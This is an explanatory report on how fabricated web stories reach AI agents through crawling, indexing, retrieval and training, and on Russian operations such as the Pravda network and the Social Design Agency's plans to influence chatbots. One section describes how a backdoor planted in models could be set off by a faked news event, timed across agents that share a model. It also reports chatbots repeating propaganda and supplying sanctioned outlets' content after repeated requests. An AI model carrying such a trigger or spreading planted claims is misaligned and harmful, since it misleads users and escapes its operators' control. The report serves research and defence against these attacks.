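# Fabricated news in search results and the timing of AI agents' behaviour

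## How a news story on the web reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its learning stops at a certain date, so companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic let their models search the web for later information. Many models now also work as agents, which means they are connected to tools that let them search, send messages, buy things or run commands. A web page that an agent reads can change what it does next.

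People and governments have begun publishing false stories so that AI systems will find and repeat them. Someone who publishes such a story might also be able to choose when many AI agents change their behaviour. In the most serious version, somebody has already planted a hidden behaviour in the agents, and it starts when they receive news of a certain event. Nobody has observed this whole attack, but parts of it have happened and other parts have worked in experiments.

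To see where delays arise, suppose that at nine in the morning someone posts a false report that a bridge in a small town has collapsed.

### From publication to the search results

Posting the page takes seconds, and it is the only step whose timing the author fully controls. The page must then wait for a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents. According to Google's guide to its search engine, the web has no central register of pages, so Google finds new ones by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists that site owners submit. Its software determines which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to take from each.

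That wait can last from hours to weeks. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates*, John Mueller of Google says that search engines return to some pages several times a day and to others once every few months. New stories on Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, often get several visits a day. A site owner who asks Google to visit a page can expect to wait a few days to a few weeks. According to IndexNow, a service that sites use to notify Bing, Yandex and other search engines of changes, engines can take days or even weeks to discover a change without a notice. A notice tends to shorten the wait, according to IndexNow's *FAQ*, but each engine still decides whether to include the page. The bridge story could therefore become searchable the same day on a site that crawlers visit constantly, but on a site they rarely visit it might take weeks or never appear.

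The next step after the visit is indexing, in which Google's software analyses the page and may store it in the search index, the searchable copy of web pages from which a search engine draws its results. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so fifty copies of the bridge story may produce fewer than fifty results. Google doesn't guarantee that it will visit a page, store it or show it in the results.

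AI companies run their own crawlers. OpenAI has one bot that supplies ChatGPT's search results, another that collects pages for possible use in training, and a third that opens pages when a user's question requires it. Anthropic divides the work the same way, and the *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, sorts AI companies' bots into the same categories of crawler, search and assistant. A user who pastes the address of the bridge story into a chat doesn't have to wait for the page to be indexed, because the assistant bot opens it directly. OpenAI publishes one waiting time, of about 24 hours, but it applies to changes in a site's permissions for bots, not to how soon a new page appears.

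When a query arrives, the search engine ranks the matching pages in its index. Google's engine weighs hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location and language. A page's rank strongly affects whether people read it. Golebiewski and boyd reported in *Data Voids* (2018) that fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone to the next page of results. Ranking now also shapes AI answers. Google tells site owners that its AI features draw on its ordinary index and ranking systems, and that a page must be in the index before those features can show it.

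Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of making pages rank higher in search results. SEO poisoning is the manipulation of rankings so that harmful or false pages appear high in the results. The term comes from computer security. By about 2010 criminals were routinely getting pages that carried malware to rank high in searches for whatever was in the news, so a person looking for reports of a celebrity's death might land on a fake virus scanner. Political uses drew attention later. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, the researcher danah boyd recalls watching people surround new terms with their own material. Companies had long claimed a distinctive search term to bring customers to one website, but these people wanted to draw searchers into a whole body of material. Google's spam policy now forbids creating pages for every variation of a search when the main purpose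 is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

### From a query to an answer or an action

An agent can find the bridge story by searching only when its query matches the story, and the story's writer has little control over this. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, the company's model Claude decides for itself when to search. It searches for subjects such as recent events and news, and answers from memory on established facts. OpenAI also leaves the choice to the model. Claude typically runs one to three searches for a question about a single fact, and can run ten or more for a comparison. Google's AI features send out several related queries at once, so a question about traffic in the town might turn up the bridge story even if the user never mentioned a bridge.

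The delay at this step depends on what the agents are for. An agent that checks local news every hour would probably come across the story within an hour of its appearance in the search results, while an agent that compares insurance prices might never come across it.

Retrieval is quick once the query is sent. The system fetches web pages or other documents while the model is answering and adds their text to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Claude's searches run within a single request, before the model finishes its reply. Long research reports are slower, and OpenAI allows several minutes for them.

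The text a model receives may still be out of date. OpenAI's agents search the live web by default, but developers can restrict them to saved content, in which case they would miss the bridge story until a copy of the page was saved. Anthropic warns that its tool for fetching pages keeps copies, which may differ from the version now online. These delays also slow corrections. If the site's owner deletes the false page, Google may take weeks or months to revisit it and detect the deletion, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

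Retrieval poisoning, also called RAG poisoning, exploits this step by planting false pages for AI systems to fetch while answering. The bridge story would be an example if its author wrote it for a chatbot to find and cite. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, stresses that it is faster than an attack on training data, working on the live web at once and leaving the model itself unchanged. The effect should therefore fade when the false page drops out of the results or better pages displace it.

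The model then answers or acts. A person who reads an answer may doubt it, but an agent with permission to sell shares or send out a warning can do so in the same run, moments after reading the story. Operators can interrupt this with an action delay, an enforced wait between reading a report and acting on it. They can also require confirmation from an independent source, one that learned of the event by its own means rather than by copying another report. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers restrict searches to chosen websites, which would keep out the bridge story unless it appeared on one of them.

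### The slower route through training

The bridge story could also enter a model's training data, the text from which the model learns. A training crawler collects the page, and the company then cleans the collected material. The page can affect people this way only after a model trained on it is released. Many pages are discarded before training. Anthropic's filtering of the data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model included removing duplicates and sorting material by type.

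The dates of recent models show roughly how long the delay can be. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model's training data ends in January 2026 and the model was released on 9 June. The next model in the line has training data up to June 2026 and was released on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. A web page published in early February 2026 was therefore too late for Fable 5 and could enter the Fable line only with Fable 5.1, almost seven months after publication. Even then, it would not affect all agents at once, because a company's models differ in how recent their data is. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8.

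The person who publishes a page does not control any of these dates. The company decides when to collect pages, train the model and release it, and its customers decide when to switch to the new model. Training is still attractive to a manipulator because whatever a model has learned from a page stays in the model after the page is gone.

LLM (large language model) grooming can use either route. It means publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it and repeat its claims. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) cites the example of the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in tens of thousands of articles a week.

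### Data voids and breaking news

A false page has the best chance of reaching a model when it has little competition. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for a search subject with little or no reliable material, where whatever does exist fills the results. His report with boyd gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas place of roughly 500 people. A search for the name returned mostly pages that software had generated for every town in the country, and they judged that new material could reach the first page of results with little effort.

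Their first list of data voids had three entries. It covered names in breaking news, search terms with a racist or otherwise discriminatory slant, and searches that reflect a social bias without anyone's having planned it, such as image searches for "CEO" that return mostly white men. In the fuller edition of 2019, Golebiewski and boyd describe five types:

- Breaking news: many people suddenly search for a name before reliable reports about it exist.
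- Strategic new terms: manipulators invent a phrase, build up material around it, and then bring it into wider use, often through the news media.
- Outdated terms: writers have given up a term that people still search for, and manipulators supply the fresh pages that search engines favour.
- Fragmented concepts: related ideas carry separate vocabularies, so people of different politics search with different words and find different information.
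- Problematic queries: disturbing search terms keep returning bad results until somebody produces better pages that outrank them.

Nieman Lab (2019) singled out breaking news as the type of data void, or gap in reliable search results, in which journalists are most directly involved. It also matters most for timing, because the gap opens suddenly and closes once proper reporting arrives. Golebiewski and boyd's main case is a mass shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before. As the news spread, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town, and then the gunman, to Antifa, a loose far-left movement. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results and the autocomplete suggestions. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but the search page cut off the attribution,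 so the claim read as fact.

The people behind the rumour did not choose its date. They were reacting to a real shooting, which had prompted many people to search for news. Somebody who invents an event can choose its date but lacks that rush of searches, and must either prompt people to search or rely on agents that check the news anyway. A manipulator can also attach a false story to a real event. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. Searches for the name had previously turned up only an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant, and Sadeghi found that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. By contrast, all but one of the leading chatbots gave a correct account of the massacre at Bucha, which news organisations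 had covered heavily in many languages.

### Backdoors, triggers and shared models

In all the cases so far, the false story changes what a system says about the story's own subject. A backdoor would let a story set off unrelated behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. For example, a model whose trigger is a certain date might write sound code until that date appears in its input, and flawed code from then on. A trigger could also be a string of characters or news of an event. If somebody had planted a backdoor triggered by news of the bridge's collapse, the invented report would be a faked trigger event, which is a false report of an event, published to make systems with that trigger respond.

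Such an attack would use both training and retrieval. The backdoor would enter slowly, most likely through training, as it has in poisoning experiments, and the attacker could not choose when the company released the model. The trigger could follow months later through retrieval, which would take hours or days.

A false story could also reach many agents, because agents that look separate often share a model or a search index. Agents that run on the same version of a model have the same learned behaviour, including any backdoor. Microsoft, for instance, uses Bing to provide web search for the OpenAI models on its cloud service, so agents belonging to unconnected businesses can search the same index. A false report that ranked high on Bing could reach all of them.

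However, agents that share components, such as a model or a search index, will not necessarily respond to a story at the same time. Agents word their queries differently and search from different places. Some read saved copies of pages, and some may search only approved sites. IndexNow explains why one engine may index a page that another does not, which suggests that timing would vary even more among agents on different engines. Even agents that share both a model and an index would each respond only after their own next search on the subject. An hourly news monitor would run that search within the hour, but most other agents have no fixed time for it.

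## The Pravda network and the dispute over whether it changed chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is the best-documented example of a group of websites that may exist mainly to influence AI systems. Researchers broadly agree about what it publishes, but disagree about whether it has changed chatbots' answers and why its pages appear in them.

### Who runs the network and what it publishes

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, had set up the sites, but not who decides what the network is for. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer who previously worked for a firm that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence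 tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

NewsGuard counted 150 sites. About 40 are in Russian and carry the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, about 70 target European countries, and about 30 target countries elsewhere. The rest cover themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, lists 182 web addresses but counts only 97 distinct sites, because many of the addresses redirect to one another. It also excludes two sister networks that target places in Ukraine and Russia, which probably explains much of the difference from NewsGuard's count.

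The sites copy articles from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, and do no reporting of their own. Software translates the text, leaving telltale errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil, Russia and China. One article can appear on dozens of sites, but none of the copies is an independent source. NewsGuard found 207 provably false claims on the network, including stories about secret American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine.

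Hardly anyone reads these pages. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, while RT's main site gets an estimated 14.4 million visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project also found 67 Telegram channels linked from the network's home pages, and half of them had eight subscribers or fewer.

The most widely repeated fact about the network is that it publishes 3.6 million articles a year. This is an estimate from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project picked ten sites at random and counted what each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025. The total was 2,134 articles, or 213.4 per site. Scaling this up to the whole network gave 20,273 articles every two days, and more than 3.6 million a year. (The multiplication contains a small slip, since 97 sites at that rate would publish about 20,700.)

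In the sample, the Serbian-language site published 1,112 articles, more than the other nine sites together, while the site for Guinea-Bissau published three. Without the Serbian site, the same calculation gives about two million articles a year. However, the American Sunlight Project considers its own estimate too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, such as the one for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days.

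NewsGuard and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* both presented the figure as the number of articles published in 2024, although the sample came from 2025. According to the website Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, later estimated that the network published about 6,000 articles a day in 2024. That would be roughly 2.2 million for the year. The institute also found that output later reached as many as 23,000 articles a day.

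### Why the American Sunlight Project thought AI was the target

The American Sunlight Project inferred the network's purpose from its design. The sites are hard for people to use because they have no search function, photographs overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. Their operators made no visible effort to attract readers, though other Russian operations have spent heavily to reach Americans.

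The sites suit automated visitors much better. Viginum had already found that the operators used search engine optimisation, and the same text appears at many addresses, so crawlers can collect it repeatedly. The American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the most likely audience was software, and it coined the term "LLM grooming" for the technique.

This inference is reasonable but indirect. The researchers had no internal documents from TigerWeb and ran no tests on chatbots. The earlier NewsGuard audit they cited concerned stories from a different source, the propagandist John Mark Dougan. They also proposed two other motives, either of which could coexist with LLM grooming. The operators might want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or want people to see the same claim in several places and so find it more believable.

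Links from Wikipedia fit all three motives. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), working with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Most of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages. The links could bring the network's claims to human readers and to any AI system that reads Wikipedia.

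The argument from dates is weaker. The American Sunlight Project says the network was created in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign that chatbots were the target. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and a footnote in the American Sunlight Project's own report also gives early 2022. The dates may refer to different groups of sites. If the earlier date is right, the operators did not start the network because of ChatGPT, though they could still have targeted AI later.

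The clearest statement of intent comes from Dougan, an American fugitive who lives in Moscow. At a meeting there in January 2025, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has republished his false stories, but NewsGuard does not identify him as one of its managers. His remark therefore shows that a prominent pro-Kremlin propagandist had this aim, but TigerWeb's aim remains uncertain.

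### Two audits with very different results

Two groups tested chatbots directly within a few weeks of each other. NewsGuard published its audit in March 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran theirs on 22 April and published it as *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
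| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 questions |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The audits nearly agree on how often the network's pages turned up, as the last row shows, though that row has attracted less attention than the one above it. They differ widely on how often a chatbot passed on a false claim, and that rate depends heavily on how the researchers asked their questions and scored the answers.

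NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. For each claim it wrote an "innocent" question that asked whether the claim was true, a "leading" question that assumed it was true, and a "malign" request designed to produce misinformation. Some of the malign requests included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Two thirds of the prompts thus pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. NewsGuard's article gives only a combined rate for all three styles, which does not show how often a neutral question produced a false answer.

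Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of their questions from NewsGuard's. Another three covered broad claims that major news organisations had already debunked, and five covered very specific claims from the network's own stories, with names or places too obscure for anyone to have checked. They put every question to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in four separate sessions per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 32 answers to each question.

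How often the chatbots cited the network clearly depended on the type of question. None of the 96 answers to the broad questions cited it. The 160 answers to the questions from NewsGuard contained 14 citations, and the 160 answers to the obscure questions contained 20.

Scoring made at least as much difference. NewsGuard sorted answers into debunks (48%), non-responses (18%) and misinformation (33%). It counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a warning to be careful. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether the chatbot confirmed the claim. Under their rule, a non-response counts as not supporting the claim, and so would many answers that repeat it with a warning.

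NewsGuard asked a chatbot whether members of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a story that came from a staged video. The chatbot replied that they "reportedly" had, and attributed this to an article on Pravda EN. NewsGuard counted the answer as repeating the claim as fact, but another coder might decide that the chatbot had only described what a named website had published. Most readers would probably come away believing the story, so NewsGuard's stricter rule has some merit.

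The choice of chatbots also affected the results. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and its answers to the same question varied more between sessions. Copilot gave almost all of the answers that cited the network, so close to a third of its 104 answers may have done so, compared with an average of 8% across the four chatbots. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so readers cannot calculate its rate for the same four.

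### What each side makes of the other's case

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or a full coding scheme, that it used obscure prompts written to evade safety filters, and that it mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The objection about prompts is strong. The objection about mixing is too broad, because NewsGuard published definitions of its three categories and counted an answer that refuted the claim as a debunk. The remaining disagreement is over answers that repeat a claim and add a caution.

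NewsGuard had defended its method in the audit itself, saying it wanted to cover the different ways people use chatbots. Some people do use them to produce propaganda, which justifies including the malign requests, but the combined rate is still not a good estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

The false answers are also hard to attribute to the Pravda network. NewsGuard's percentages imply that about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network, so at least 95 of the false answers contained no such link. Some came from the two chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have drawn on RT or on social media posts. NewsGuard acknowledges that the network only republishes claims that exist elsewhere, and argues that blocking the sites would therefore not be enough. For the same reason, a chatbot could have repeated the same claims if the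 network had never existed.

In November 2025 Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. Radina calls the test anecdotal, and it took place eight months after NewsGuard publicised those claims. The test suggests that a false answer can disappear once someone publishes a correction, but it cannot show that NewsGuard's original result was wrong.

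Alyukov and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the threat, because propagandists overstate their own influence to justify their budgets. Radina gives the example of Dougan, who told Australia's ABC that the websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues propose data voids as an alternative explanation to grooming. They suggest that the chatbots cited the network because they could find no better sources. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they argue, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But the citations appeared only when the researchers asked about obscure details that reliable outlets had not covered.

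This is good evidence against a broad change in what the models had learned, but weaker evidence against retrieval poisoning. Retrieval poisoning works best where a false page has little competition, so citations would cluster on obscure subjects even if the operators had planned to poison retrieval. The data void explains why a page appeared in an answer, but the operators may still have published the page for that purpose.

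Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at particular data voids. They think it unlikely because the network copies nearly everything that pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a campaign aimed at voids would be more selective. But a network that copies so much into dozens of languages will fill many voids without anyone choosing them, so its behaviour is consistent with either view.

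A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), complicates both explanations. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election of 2026. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. The Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects.

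Data voids cannot easily explain citations on subjects that many reliable outlets have covered. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants select sources in Russian. They found similar exposure, at 20.9%, in Russian-language answers about the 2026 Swedish election. The answers were generally factual, so these figures measure how often the sources appeared, not how often the assistants spread falsehoods.

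How often chatbots cite Russian sources also depends on the question. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine, almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and biased questions produced such citations more often. According to the website Riddle, questions about NATO or peace talks produced links to these sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees.

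### Tests from 2026

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on the most direct follow-up to the 2025 audits. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, all of which first appeared after December 2025 began. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each claim and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. They used no malign requests.

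On average the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the mistake. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, assessed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did only some of this as "muddled" and treated them as a kind of failure.

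NPR also describes an answer of the kind that the earlier auditors had disagreed about. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published it, and the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing but doubted that it does much good that far into an answer.

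The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse. Google's debunked the claims most of the time, Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR found that chatbots completely failed to challenge a claim less often than ordinary search results did, while AI summaries did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Companies can evidently change how their systems respond to particular questions once they know about them, so repeating an old test may make a system look safer than it is on new claims.

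The large apparent improvement from NewsGuard's 48% debunk rate in 2025 to the 2026 result is not a direct measure of progress, because the claims, chatbots and styles of question all changed. NewsGuard had also written fact-checks of all 15 claims, whereas *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) found that two models repeated Kremlin-aligned claims in about seven in ten answers on subjects without mainstream coverage.

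Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, instead examined whether chatbots would supply material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Its findings, published in September 2026, concern RT, Sputnik and similar outlets, not the Pravda network itself. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised the outlets' articles on request, with links and quotations, according to The Insider, a news site. Vibe, from the French company Mistral, and Gemini resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the chatbots sometimes continued even after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

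The results show that most of the chatbots had no firm block on well-known propaganda sites. The testers had asked for these outlets by name, so the results are not evidence that RT shapes answers to ordinary questions. Blocking the Pravda network would be harder than blocking well-known sites like RT, because its operators keep adding new addresses.

### Whether the network has entered training data

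None of these tests shows that a model learned a claim from the Pravda network during training. When a chatbot links to a page, the simplest explanation is that it found the page through a search.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined the slower route, through training data. For the study, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That was still a tiny share of the archive, which collects around two billion pages in each monthly release.

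Developers' filtering may still keep an archived page out of a model. DFRLab tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by entering the first sentence of an article and checking whether the model produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about Ukrainian "biolabs" that Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

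The same test cannot answer the question for the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but the Reliable Russian News result is a reason for caution about that prediction. However, a model might absorb a claim without being able to recite the article, and the test would miss that.

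Some developers already filter such material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, prepared the training data for a model covering 34 European languages. Citing research on Russian propaganda by DFRLab and CheckFirst, the company used lists of banned websites to remove propaganda sources. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the data, so it sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by subject and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Filtering by subject can catch copies of a false story on unlisted sites, but it also removes accurate writing on the same subjects.

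### Steady volume and the choice of a moment

The audits contain only one rough measure of speed. A chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025 for the Azov story, and Sadeghi and Blachez published NewsGuard's audit on 6 March, so the article took at most two weeks to appear in an answer. It may have taken only hours, but nobody recorded when the article first became available to the chatbot.

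The network's operators can publish quickly. They launched a site for Syria shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. On the day after an air accident in Washington in January 2025, the American Sunlight Project sampled 100 articles from the network's US site, and 20 were about the accident. In both cases the operators were reacting to events they had not chosen.

An election is a better test of timing because its date is known in advance and a manipulator has an obvious reason to concentrate on the days before it. In Latvia, however, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in exposure to hostile-state sources before the vote. They take this as a sign that how the assistants retrieved sources mattered more than coordinated interference. But there may have been no coordinated effort, so the finding does not prove that one would fail.

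The network publishes thousands of articles a day, so it has a good chance of having something in the search index when a person or an agent asks about an obscure subject. But its operators do not decide when anyone will ask. To make many agents respond at a chosen hour, they would need a particular story to enter the index on time and rank well in searches the agents were already making. None of the audits tested whether they could do that.

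## The Social Design Agency's leaked plan for false reference sites

Researchers have had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from its websites. The evidence is more direct for the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that runs influence campaigns for the Russian presidential administration and is under US, UK and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. In them, the agency plans copies of Wikipedia, news outlets and invented think tanks, and its targets include search engines and AI chatbots.

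### Where the files came from

Unknown hackers announced that they had broken into the agency's network and put the files online, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian fact-checking outlet, was the first to report on the files, in May 2026.

Media.am thought the files were probably genuine but warned that someone could have mixed in forgeries. Most of the files carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were real because of their content and style. Some of the files also resemble SDA documents that became public in 2024. The two reporters checked 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing system. Using historical internet records, they confirmed that all 42 had existed and that almost all had used the same Russian internet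 address, which also appears in the files. This match would be hard to forge, so it supports the screenshots, but it doesn't confirm every number in the planning papers.

### What the agency planned

Bloomberg calls the programme Project 2026. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, an English translation of the main planning file, lists eight separate projects, most with monthly targets. They include a think tank with sites in four languages, a system for tracking French opposition figures, and a news outlet called Yerevan First. Two others are "self-populating knowledge bases" for Germany and Armenia, planned as copies of Wikipedia in which staff would rewrite selected articles.

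The monthly targets were the same for both countries. Staff would edit 100 articles, promote edited articles in search engines 200 times, and "train" six AI platforms on them, with a target of 500.

The file does not explain what "training" means or what the 500 refers to. The agency cannot train ChatGPT or Gemini itself. Its staff may have meant to publish articles where crawlers would collect them, or to paste them into chatbots, hoping the models would learn from the conversations. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, which summarises Fact Investigation Platform's findings, the agency wanted systems such as ChatGPT to answer questions about political figures in ways that suited the Kremlin.

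The files concern a different organisation from TigerWeb, so they do not settle the Pravda network's purpose. They are also partly sales documents, and the agency may have mentioned AI because it expected the client to pay for it. Even so, they would show that a Kremlin contractor considered influence over chatbots worth selling. In *“Pashinyan’s illness,” “looming war with Russia,” and “gas chambers on Mount Ararat”*, The Insider infers that the client approved the Armenian knowledge base because it appears on the list for 2026. A proposed site for the Armenian diaspora is not on the list and apparently received no money.

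The think tanks were meant to give journalists a source to quote. In a proposal for an institute in Haifa, the agency acknowledged that its propaganda lacked such a "legitimate information source", according to *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* (Blau, 2026). The agency budgeted about 8.8 million roubles ($125,000) for the first six months, including salaries for three Israeli founders. Blau found no sign in the documents that anyone ever set the institute up.

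Another of the invented institutes, the World Center for Strategic Studies, does have a website, which publishes articles from established journals rewritten to favour Russia. Baker and Bengani compared one of its lead articles with the original, a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations. The rewritten version concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis, a conclusion absent from the original. An AI system that retrieved the article might mistake this altered copy for a second expert opinion.

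### The Armenian sites and the election

Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had been moving the country away from Russia and towards the European Union, and he faced a parliamentary election in June 2026. Baker and Bengani found three sites with pages about Armenia copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia. The main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Someone registers the three sites |
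| 14 April | Date in the metadata of SDA's proposal for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia |
| 7 June | Armenia votes |
| 9 June | The hosting company suspends the three sites |

The evidence that the sites belonged to the agency is good but circumstantial. The agency proposed using a host in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and one of the sites, Spyurk (Armenian for "diaspora"), was hosted by a company with an office there. News sites run by SNG-Media, a group that works with the agency, credited Spyurk for photographs that were available from Wikipedia and other ordinary sources. Spyurk's page about the diaspora omitted references to the break-up of the Soviet Union.

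The proposal is dated 14 April, but the three sites had existed for months by then. The planning file also describes the Armenian project as under way, with more than 50,000 pages in its database. This file appears to be the document that Baker and Bengani date to 15 January. The April date may be when somebody last saved or copied the proposal. If so, the agency began work at least four months before the election, rather than the two months that the April date suggests.

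Even a January start was late by the agency's own estimates. The Insider quotes the agency's promise that, after six months, the project's sites would appear on the first pages of results for more than half of the targeted searches. Sites registered in January would have reached that point in July, after the vote. Either the agency meant the reference sites to last beyond the election or it planned them badly. Bad planning is plausible, since the agency's pitch for Yerevan First wrongly gave the year of the election as 2025.

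It is also unclear who could read the sites. Before the election, The Insider found that ordinary visitors could not open Spyurk because all its pages redirected to Google's home page. Such a site could still be useful if crawlers received the articles, but nobody has published a test of what crawlers received.

Pashinyan's party won 49.9% of the vote and 64 seats, while the pro-Russian party Strong Armenia came second with 23.3%. Russia's wider campaign failed to remove him. The result does not show whether the reference sites influenced anyone, and they were suspended two days too late to protect voters. The hosting company did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the suspension.

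### Working to a political calendar

Other Russian sites followed election dates more closely. Yerevan First published in a neutral tone for a couple of years before the agency began using it against Pashinyan in late 2025, according to The Insider. It also carried articles backdated to before its domain was registered, which made the site look older to search engines.

Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories, prepared sites for two elections at once. In *Noise Without Effect*, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) found 17 sites aimed at France that had been dormant since November and December 2025. They began publishing in earnest in early March, as the campaign for France's municipal elections was starting. Another 56 sites targeted Armenia and published 37,370 articles between November and late May, about 95% of them duplicates. The Armenian election explains only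 part of that pattern, because output rose in the weeks before the vote but had also risen in January and February, with 742 articles on 14 January alone.

The timing of individual stories is clearer. *Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, a group that tracks Storm-1516, dates four new false stories about Armenia to April and ten to May. Four of the ten appeared between 26 and 28 May, less than two weeks before the vote.

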